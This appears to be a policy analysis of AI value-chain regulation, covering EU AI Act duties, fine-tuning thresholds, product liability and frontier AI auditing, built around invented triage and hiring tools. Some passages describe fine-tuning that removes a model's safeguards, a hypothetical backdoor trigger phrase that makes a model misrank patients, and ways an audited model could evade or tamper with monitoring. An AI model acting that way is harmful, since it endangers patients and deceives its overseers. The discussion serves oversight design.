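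The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the model's developer to keep two sets of documents. The first describes how the developer trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for this set, but customers can't. The second must give companies that want to build on the model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own duties under the AI Act.

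artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists what the customers' set must contain at a minimum, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, size, architecture and licence, the type and maximum length of inputs, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of the training data. The triage company can therefore find out whether the developer permits use in emergency medicine and how long a nurse's notes can be.

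The list doesn't include test results, a record of failures at other customers, or a warning before the developer replaces the model. The general duty to explain limitations may partly fill this gap, since it is hard to explain a model's weaknesses without test results. But the developer may protect its trade secrets, so it could offer a short summary instead. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to give customers any of this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

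The company can also get information through its contracts with suppliers. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies that this duty names. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) had reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to model developers and penalise breaches. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, which could help a small company that would otherwise have to accept whatever terms a large developer offers.

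Written agreements don't suit every supply chain. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) notes that many companies rent a model through a cloud service and have no contract with its developer. An AI agent may also use a search engine whose operator doesn't know it is supplying a high-risk system. The think tank CERRE (2025), which published Schnurr's paper, says the Act barely addresses platforms that host many models.

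Since July 31, 2026, a company can also complain to the European Commission if a developer breaks the rules for general-purpose models, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The channel covers the documents required by Article 53 but not the written agreement under Article 25. Complaints are confidential, but the company must identify itself to the Commission, so one that can't easily change models may hesitate to complain.

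### When does a customer become the provider?

The triage company starts out as the provider of its assistant. Under Article 25, another organisation becomes the provider if it does one of the following:

- puts its name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

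A hospital chain that resells the assistant under its own brand therefore becomes its provider, although a contract can leave the duties with the triage company. The other two cases are harder to judge. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys a tool for screening applicants to entry-level jobs, then starts using it to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. If the retailer only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provides, it is unclear whether that counts as one, even though the change could affect some groups more than others.

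A company can also become a provider without changing the software. If it builds a recruiting tool on a general chat assistant, the new purpose is enough to make it a provider. But if HR staff rank the candidates themselves and only ask the assistant to summarise CVs, it is unclear whether the purpose has changed. An AI agent might also start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. Schnurr argues that Article 25 is poorly suited to this because it rests on the assumption that somebody chose the new purpose.

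When the role passes to a new provider, the original provider must cooperate. Since the 2026 amendment, this expressly includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. That would be far more useful to the triage company than the list in Annex XII. However, the duty applies to the original provider of an AI system, and it doesn't apply if that provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. A sentence in a chatbot's terms of service might be enough. The exemption doesn't remove a developer's separate duties under Article 53 or the need for a written agreement.

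Schnurr also describes a hospital where no single company has made a substantial modification, yet patients are less safe. One program estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another, from a different vendor, monitors patients on the ward and uses that estimate to set how readily it sounds an alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its program under a plan it declared in advance, and the estimates for elderly patients improve. The second program now receives estimates that differ from those in its validation tests, so its alarms may become less reliable. Only the hospital can see both programs working, but it may not know that it has to retest the second one.

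### How much fine-tuning makes a new model?

A company that modifies the model itself can become a model provider too. The Act doesn't specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

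Suppose the triage company builds on the invented frontier model from the discussion of state laws, which has 300 billion parameters and took 1.02 × 10^26 operations to train. A third of that is 3.4 × 10^25. The company fine-tunes the model on 50,000 old hospital cases of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 150 million tokens. By the same estimate as before, this takes

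6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^8) = 2.7 × 10^20 operations.

The threshold is about 126,000 times higher. To reach it, the company would have to train on about 19 trillion tokens, nearly half as many as the developer used in its main training run.

If a company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25. For this model, that is a tenth of the normal threshold. A company could become a model provider partly because the developer kept that figure secret. The triage company is far below this lower threshold as well.

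The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more computing power on a larger model. But computing power doesn't measure what the model learns from that training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. Afterwards, the model complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. GPT-3.5 is out of date, but the experiment shows why a company could seriously change a model's behaviour while staying far below the threshold.

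Such a change could meet the guidelines' wider test, because a model that has lost its safeguards may pose a different systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the one-third figure more like a firm rule and says most fine-tuning falls below it. It also says that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The triage company must still test its fine-tuned assistant under the rules for high-risk products. Those tests would check for wrong urgency scores, but probably not for help with biological weapons. The model's developer tested for that help before the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned version may never have been checked for whether it still refuses to give it.

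The developer may still be responsible if it does the fine-tuning on its own servers. Under the guidelines, control over the weights can help determine who modified the model. If the developer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuned version remains part of its model, and the developer must continue to assess systemic risk. This would be sensible, because the developer already has the necessary tests and staff.

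A company that crosses the threshold needs to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce the risks of the modified model, as a frontier developer would.

A company can also become a model provider without training anything. If a developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU takes on the provider's duties. A start-up that overlooked this exclusion could become responsible for a frontier model it had never modified.

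### Two chatbots on the same model

The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. OpenAI's ChatGPT is one such system. If another company builds a rival chatbot on the same model, a national authority normally supervises that chatbot.

| | Developer's own chatbot | Rival on the same model |
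|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of the model | AI Office | AI Office |
| Supervisor of the chatbot | AI Office | National authority |
| What the seller knows about the model's tests | Everything the developer knows | What the developer shares |
| Who can retrain the model | The seller | The developer, or the rival if the terms allow it |

The exceptions are in the European Commission's *Article 75*. National authorities keep responsibility for:

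- AI related to products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- AI for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions;
- AI for the administration of justice.

The developer would therefore answer to a national authority if it sold its own triage assistant, but to the AI Office if it sold its own CV-screening tool. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, no matter who trained the model.

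This arrangement makes sense when a fault could lie in either the model or the chatbot, because one authority can examine both. A national authority may have to investigate the rival's chatbot without knowing much about the model. If the chatbot is a high-risk system and the authority can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. A national authority that suspects a fault in the developer's own chatbot can ask the AI Office to act, but the office may take up to four months to say whether it will, which is a long time if the chatbot is harming people.

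Both sellers have the same basic duties to their users. Since August 2026, both have had to ensure that people can tell they are talking to an AI. Cooley explains that since December 2, EU law has also banned systems that predictably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, if the provider hasn't added adequate safeguards. The rival can't defend itself by saying that somebody else trained the model.

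### What must an injured patient prove?

Regulators can take a dangerous product off the market, but that doesn't compensate the people the product has already hurt. EU law has made producers liable for defective products since 1985, and a new Product Liability Directive updated the rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The directive expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law.

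ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries even if it wasn't careless, but not for money a customer loses. Suppose the triage assistant ranks a patient with sepsis as non-urgent, and the patient loses a leg after waiting four hours. The patient doesn't have to show that the company was negligent, but must still prove that the assistant was defective, that the patient suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

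The defect is harder to prove here than the damage. An assistant that catches 92% of urgent patients misses 8%, so one wrong score doesn't prove that it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The patient would need evidence of a pattern, such as poor results for everyone with the same symptoms. The company could also argue that the infection was too advanced for faster treatment to save the leg, or that the nurse would have made the same decision without the assistant.

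The directive makes this easier. Once the patient has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Such rules could include the AI Act's accuracy requirements once they apply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

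The patient can also sue the maker of a defective component, and the model's developer probably counts as one. The developer is not liable if the fault came from the design of the triage assistant or from the triage company's instructions. If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either.

A woman whom the CV-screening tool wrongly rejects can't claim compensation under the directive, because discrimination alone doesn't count as damage. She would have to rely on anti-discrimination law. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The incidents with escaped AI agents revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies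 clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

### Is a chatbot a product in American law?

U.S. courts have had to decide whether product liability covers chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service and that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

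In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into the app.

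The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Other courts don't have to follow her ruling. Model suppliers still have reason to worry, because the ruling suggests that a supplier closely involved in building a product could share liability for it.

### Contracts that pass the risk downstream

Developers can use contracts to limit what they owe their customers. Suppose the triage company pays €40,000 a year to use the model, and the developer's terms limit its liability to one year's fees. If a court orders the triage company to pay the injured patient €2 million, the company may recover only €40,000 from the developer, even if the model caused the error. The limit doesn't bind the patient, because the directive doesn't allow companies to contract out of liability to injured people. If the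 award bankrupts the triage company, the patient can still sue the developer, but would have to prove that the model itself was defective.

Sellers of finished products can use similar terms. JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA. The new directive doesn't change that, because it doesn't cover lost money.

In theory, a customer that dislikes such terms can choose another developer. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models what happens when switching is expensive. In the model, an AI vendor decides how much harm to prevent by comparing the cost of prevention with the penalties it expects, which require evidence. The customer can collect evidence by monitoring the product, but has less reason to do so if it can't credibly threaten to leave. In the paper's worked example, a customer with evidence can recover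 a share of its losses equal to 1/(1 + s), where s is the cost of switching.

With no prevention, the chance of harm in the example is 60%. If s is 9, the customer can recover a tenth of its losses, and the vendor does only enough prevention to lower the chance to 37%. If s is 1, the customer can recover half, and the chance falls to 27%. Adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose these inputs for illustration, so the results show the direction of each effect but not its real size.

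They also find that liability based on the harm itself makes vendors more careful even when nobody can verify their precautions. This supports letting patients sue developers. In practice, though, a patient still needs evidence of a defect, and the developer may hold most of it, so the directive's disclosure rules matter a good deal.

Developers can reply that downstream companies know best how the product is used. The triage company decided to sell its product to emergency departments, wrote the instructions and chose the score that marks a patient as urgent. The developer knows none of the hospitals. Schnurr thinks responsibility should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, which for most triage errors is the triage company. He also warns that developers may stop supplying medical companies if the duties to share information look uncertain or excessive. Microsoft and Apple are among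 the CERRE members that supported his papers or commented on them, and large suppliers benefit from light duties. But the warning is plausible, because a developer can already forbid medical use in its terms.

Knowing how the model will be used isn't enough if the model changes. Suppose the developer replaces the model overnight, and the new version no longer interprets "SOB" in a nurse's notes as shortness of breath. The triage company could catch this by repeating its tests, but only if it knew about the replacement in time. It would be fair for the company to answer for its choice of use, its tests and its instructions, and for the developer to answer for unannounced changes and known faults it didn't disclose. The written agreement under Article 25 is a natural place to set these terms, but a small company can insist on them only if there is another suitable model it could use.

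## Who audits what, and when?

A contract can require a developer to warn the triage company about faults and changes, but the company can check little of what the developer tells it. Outside auditors and regulators can check more, but they work under different laws, and none follows a model from training to use in the emergency department.

### Three layers of audits

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) proposes three kinds of audit, all carried out by independent outsiders. A governance audit would examine the developer, including how it designs models and who is responsible for what. A model audit would test the model itself before release. An application audit would check a product built on the model and keep monitoring its effects.

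Mökander and colleagues argued that auditing products would not be enough, because developers are better placed to deal with some problems, such as badly chosen training data, while others appear only in use. They also wanted each audit to support the others. For example, monitoring a product works only if the developer has a monitoring plan, and only a governance audit can confirm that the plan exists.

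Legislators have since created checks at all three levels but have mostly left them unconnected. For example, no law requires an auditor of a hiring tool in New York City to read the audit report on the developer of the model the tool uses.

| Assessor | What it examines | Evidence it sees | What triggers the check | How often | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier auditor (Illinois) | Whether a large developer follows its own safety framework | Unredacted documents; no explicit right to test the model | The developer's revenue and the model's training compute | Yearly from 2028 | Summary and redacted report |
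| AI Office (EU) | General-purpose models, and some systems built on them | Developers' reports; it can demand documents and access to the model | A new model, an incident, a complaint or a suspicion | No fixed schedule | Its final decisions on AI systems |
| Notified body (EU medical devices) | The product and the maker's quality system | Technical file and test data; the model's parameters only as a last resort | Planned sale, then major changes | At least yearly | The certificate, but not the full assessment |
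| Sector regulator (FDA) | One device with a stated use | The maker's submission, and records during inspections | Planned sale, or a change outside an agreed plan | Once, then when changes or problems arise | A listing and usually a short summary |
| Bias auditor (New York City) | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Data on applicants | An employer's use of the tool | Yearly | Summary with impact ratios |
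| Internal validator (US bank) | A model the bank uses | Design, data and later results | Planned use, then changes or poor results | Depends on the model's importance | Nothing |

### What would a frontier audit involve?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a more detailed plan for auditing developers. It proposes that independent experts use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its practices against relevant standards. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. But the paper also recommends restrictions on auditors that such organisations might find inconvenient.

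The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms that arise from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. This is much wider than the Illinois audit, which concerns catastrophic risk. Auditors would also examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

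- the auditor tests the public model while staff use a riskier one internally;
- the developer changes a filter, a tool or another setting after the test;
- parts that are safe separately become dangerous when the developer combines them;
- the public service is secure, but the servers that store the model's weights are not.

An audit can't remove all doubt, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence a result deserves. The cost figures are rough estimates.

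| Level | Duration | Typical access | What could still escape the auditor | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings, safety records, staff interviews and past incidents | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs | About $1 million or more |
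| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for what it can't test. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. Level 3 gives the auditor authority to look into anything. Level 4 borrows from arms control and is meant to work even if the company cheats whenever it can. It would be useful, for example,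 if the United States and China agreed on common safety rules and needed to verify them.

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. Levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible in January 2026. The Illinois audit doesn't clearly match any one level. Its document access and review of internal controls resemble level 2, but the auditor may not get to run even the tests expected at level 1.

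An auditor with deep access could leak trade secrets or instructions for a dangerous test, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or monitored devices. The auditor needs protection too, since a developer that sees the test questions could train its next model on them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that hides each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the developer, as financial auditors do.

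### How long does a result stay valid?

A developer can change its model the day after an audit, so the paper matches the timing of each check to how fast the thing being checked changes. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as safety culture and decision-making, once or twice a year. Events such as a release, a large training run or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automatic monitoring would cover settings that can change at any hour.

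Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company offers the model. It would also list the changes that require a new assessment. If one of those changes happened, the certificate would lose its status or drop to a lower level until an auditor had completed that assessment.

Deciding which changes to a model call for a new audit is difficult. Re-examining it after every small update would cost too much, but small updates that go unexamined could add up to a large one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. Even a rough one would improve on New York City's rule, under which a bias audit stays valid for a year if the vendor replaces the model.

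### Does a product audit need a model audit?

According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit of a downstream company is "fully credible only if" somebody has also audited the frontier model or system it builds on. They make this claim in one sentence and don't test it against real products.

Most AI devices on the FDA's list are no test of it either, because they use small models built for one purpose. UpDoc's product, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, comes closer because it contains a language model. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at that time. The FDA could still reach a decision, probably in part because a fixed medical protocol and supervising clinicians limit what depends on the model. The decision doesn't prove that the product works well, but a model audit would reveal little about that either.

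Bias audits in New York City are a clearer counterexample, because the impact ratio depends only on whom the tool selects, not on who trained the model or how. A bank's validators can likewise compare predicted defaults with actual ones. The claim is therefore too strong when an auditor can measure results directly, on the version in use and with the people it affects.

The argument for auditing the model is more convincing when product tests can't detect the problem. Suppose a saboteur has trained the model to rank patients as non-urgent whenever a rare phrase appears in their notes. The triage company tests 4,000 cases and finds no such error. The error could still affect up to about 3 in 4,000 patients, or 150 a year if the assistant handles 200,000. Only someone who can examine the training process or the model's internal workings has a good chance of finding the cause. A level 1 audit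 of the model would probably miss it too, so the fact that the model had been audited would not by itself make the triage company's result more credible.

A product auditor can sometimes work around missing information about the model. If the triage company's test cases were published online, the model may have seen the answers in training. The auditor can't check the training data but can ask a hospital for new cases. A sensible rule would require product auditors to state which of their conclusions depend on unverified facts about the model, and to ask for a model audit only for those.

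### A calendar for the two products

Suppose both example products run on a model from a large frontier developer and have been on sale in the EU and the United States since early 2026. The triage assistant has a European medical-device certificate and FDA authorisation. The New York employer that uses the CV-screening tool commissions a bias audit every October.

| Date | Concerns | What happens |
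|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2026 | CV-screening tool | Bias audit in New York City |
| November 2026 | Triage assistant | Yearly visit by the notified body |
| January 1, 2027 | Model | New York's frontier duties and most of Illinois's begin |
| August 1, 2027 | Triage assistant | EU guidance due on combining AI checks with device checks |
| October 1, 2027 | CV-screening tool | Second bias audit |
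| November 2027 | Triage assistant | Second yearly visit |
| December 2, 2027 | Both products | EU high-risk duties begin for listed uses, with an exemption for existing products |
| January 1, 2028 | Model | Illinois begins to require yearly audits |
| January 28, 2028 | Triage assistant | Deadline for its notified body to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| June 15, 2028 | Both products | The developer replaces the model |
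| August 2, 2028 | Triage assistant | EU high-risk duties begin for medical devices |
| October 1, 2028 | CV-screening tool | Third bias audit |
| November 2028 | Triage assistant | Third yearly visit |

By spring 2028, the EU's rules for hiring tools are in force, but the CV-screening tool doesn't have to meet them because it was already on sale. The developer may have hired its first Illinois auditor, who doesn't need to know about either product.

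### June 2028: the developer replaces the model

The developer gives its direct customers 30 days' notice before switching off the old version. The triage company is a direct customer, so it gets this notice on May 16. The company behind the CV-screening tool rents the model through a cloud service, which moves to the new version automatically and mentions the change in release notes that nobody at the company reads.

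| Check | Does anyone have to repeat it? | How the assessor finds out |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review of the triage assistant | Yes, before American hospitals use the new version | The triage company files a new submission |
| Notified body's assessment of the triage assistant | Probably | The triage company must report a substantial change |
| EU self-assessment of the CV-screening tool | A first assessment probably becomes due | The company has to notice the change itself |
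| New York City bias audit | Not before October | Nobody has to tell the auditor |
| Developer's safety tests | Yes, on the new model | The developer runs them and reports to the AI Office |
| Illinois audit of the developer | At the next yearly audit | The auditor reads the developer's records |

The triage company has the most urgent problem. The change control plan it agreed with the FDA covers retraining on new hospital cases but not a different underlying model. Even on the simplest route, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days of review time, so a month's notice isn't enough. If the developer won't keep the old version running, the hospitals in Illinois have to stop using the assistant on June 15 and rely on their nurses alone again.

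In the EU, the consequences depend on which starting date applies to a product that is both a medical device and a listed use. If it is December 2027, the assistant loses its exemption as an existing product when the new model is introduced, and must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements at once. If it is August 2, 2028, the new version reaches the market seven weeks before that date and can keep the exemption. Under the second reading, the company would benefit from rushing the change through before August.

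The CV-screening company may break the law without changing its software. The amended Act, published on EUR-Lex, ends the exemption when systems "are subject to significant changes in their designs", and doesn't say that the changes must come from the product's own provider. If another company replaces the model that scores the applicants, that is probably such a change. The CV-screening company would then need a full conformity assessment, even though it doesn't know the model was replaced.

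In New York City, the October 2027 audit stays valid. Suppose the old model selected 20% of men and 19% of women, a ratio of 0.95, and the new one selects 20% of men and 14% of women, a ratio of 0.70. The auditor returns in October 2028 and uses the past year's applications, which arrived at a steady rate. The old model handled them for eight and a half months and the new one for three and a half. Women's average selection rate is therefore

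(8.5 × 19% + 3.5 × 14%) / 12 = 17.5%,

and the published ratio is 17.5/20 = 0.88. It looks like a mild decline, although the tool is now treating women much worse than that. The full drop to 0.70 would not appear until the audit in October 2029, more than 15 months after the change.

### Who hears about a failure?

Suppose the new model misreads a nurse's abbreviation, and one patient dies in Munich and another in Chicago. The triage company reports the first death to Germany's medical-device authority and the second to the FDA. It has no general duty to report either death to the Illinois agency that receives incident reports about frontier models, and the deaths don't meet that law's definition of a critical safety incident. The AI Office may hear from the developer, but only if the developer learns of the deaths and concludes it must report them.

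Discrimination is reported differently. If the CV-screening tool wrongly rejects women in Munich, its provider may have to report this to the national market surveillance authority, which must notify the European Commission. If the developer sold the tool itself, it would report to the AI Office instead, as Orrick explains, and the office would have to inform the national authority. New York City has no equivalent reporting requirement for hiring tools.

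A fault in one model can look like several unrelated accidents. If six products built on the same model each cause one serious error in a month, six authorities might see one error each. The authorities could reduce this problem with little effort by asking for the model's name and version in every incident report and sharing the answers. Some downstream companies don't know the exact version, but having to report it would give them a reason to ask.

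Some questions get asked far too often. The notified body, the FDA and hundreds of customers may all ask how the developer trained the model, and each may get a different answer. The AI Office, the Illinois auditor and the security auditors the developer already hires may all review how it protects the model's weights. Yet the notified body will normally see only the information about the model that the triage company can obtain, and the Illinois auditor will not observe nurses using the model.

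### Are there enough auditors?

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a British government study that found 524 firms offering AI assurance in the UK in 2024, with more than 12,500 employees. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance. The paper also cites a 2022 study in which 37% of people who considered themselves practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. The number of firms therefore probably overstates how many experienced auditors there are.

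Far fewer people can audit a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worked full-time at outside organisations evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Brundage and colleagues think this workforce is enough to build broad coverage at the lower assurance levels if auditors also recruit from universities and large professional firms, but not at the highest levels.

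Money is less of an obstacle for the developers. If ten of them each bought a $1 million audit every year, the total would be $10 million a year, very little compared with the cost of training frontier models. But that may be too small a market for many audit firms to train specialists in biological weapons or model security.

Notified bodies face a different shortage, that of reviewers. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) surveyed all 53 bodies designated for medical devices or diagnostic tests in the EU. In October 2025 their association, Team-NB, warned that a lack of reviewers could "massively hinder" the AI Act, according to Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*. After negotiators agreed on the postponement in 2026, Team-NB still expected bottlenecks, partly because late standards make assessments more complex. Its members would benefit from easier designation, but they are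 also well placed to know how many reviewers they have.

The final amendment addressed part of this concern. Besides giving existing bodies interim permission to assess AI, it lets them submit a single application under both the AI Act and the product law, where the product law offers that option. The single application reduces paperwork but doesn't increase the number of people who know how to test a language model.

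### Sharing reports and announcing changes

A developer could share its audit report with the companies that build on its model. Under the plan by Brundage and colleagues, the developer's board and sometimes regulators would see the full report, while outsiders would get a summary. A summary is unlikely to tell the triage company enough for its technical file. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that in Illinois it is not yet clear whether the published reports will affect companies that offer tools built on the audited models.

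Cloud companies already show customers detailed security audits under confidentiality agreements, and model developers could do the same. If one $1 million audit replaced separate inquiries by 200 customers, it would cost $5,000 per customer. Developers can fairly object that anything shared with 200 companies will soon leak, so the auditor would have to leave weapons tests and security weaknesses out of the report. Customers might also mistake a good report on catastrophic risk for evidence that the model answers medical questions well. The report should therefore list what the auditor didn't examine.

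Advance notice of model changes would help the triage company more directly. A rule could require 90 days' notice, a description of the changes and access to both versions during that time. The AI Act requires a written agreement between suppliers and providers of high-risk systems, which could include these terms. Under the text on EUR-Lex, breaches of the article requiring that agreement can now lead to fines.

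Developers would have to keep old models running on expensive chips, and smaller customers would probably cover part of the cost through higher prices. Urgent repairs also need an exception, because leaving a dangerous weakness open for 90 days could hurt more people than an unannounced fix. The developer could then tell customers on the same day.

A downstream company can also check for changes in the model itself. Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, an early attempt to detect such changes through a model's programming interface. The triage company could run the same 500 old cases every night and compare the scores. If 40 scores changed overnight, it would know to stop and investigate, though some patients might already have received a wrong score.

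### Accrediting auditors and limiting the choice of auditor

Accreditation would help buyers tell a capable auditor from a cheap one. Brundage and colleagues suggest several levels of certification and a public-private body that inspects auditors and can revoke their credentials. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The British government plans to professionalise third-party AI assurance. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organisations, according to DLA Piper.

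Strict entry requirements for auditors would reduce supply just when Illinois starts to need them, while loose requirements would give weak auditors official approval. Temporary accreditation with close inspection of the first few audits might be a reasonable compromise, though the inspectors would come from the same small group of experts as the auditors.

Accreditation should also cover more than financial independence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that New York City's definition of an independent auditor concerns only the auditor's relationship with the company. The paper proposes adding minimum standards for the evidence and technology the auditor relies on. For example, if an auditor grades thousands of triage scores using the same AI model the assistant runs on, the model may repeat the assistant's mistakes and mark them as correct.

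Developers choose and pay their auditors, which can compromise the auditors' independence. Financial auditing rules often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor with equally large clients would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that frontier auditing may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take on clients that aren't frontier developers. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. Because there are so few experts, recent employees might still have to help with narrow technical questions.

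Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide fund could pay the auditors instead. The paper recommends research into these options but doesn't choose one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more accurately, and the factories then polluted less. Most of what auditors of frontier models judge can't be measured the way pollution can, so random assignment might help less, and rechecking would be harder.

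The EU has already adopted a limited version of this idea. If an AI system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment before sale, the European Commission picks the notified body, which works on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays the fees. The rule will mainly affect biometric systems, because national authorities still oversee medical devices and most other regulated products. Illinois could similarly assign auditors from an approved list. Developers would probably object to giving their secrets to an auditor they didn't choose, especially one that also works for a competitor. The state could let them reject one candidate for a stated conflict of interest, but no more, so that they can't hold out for a lenient auditor.
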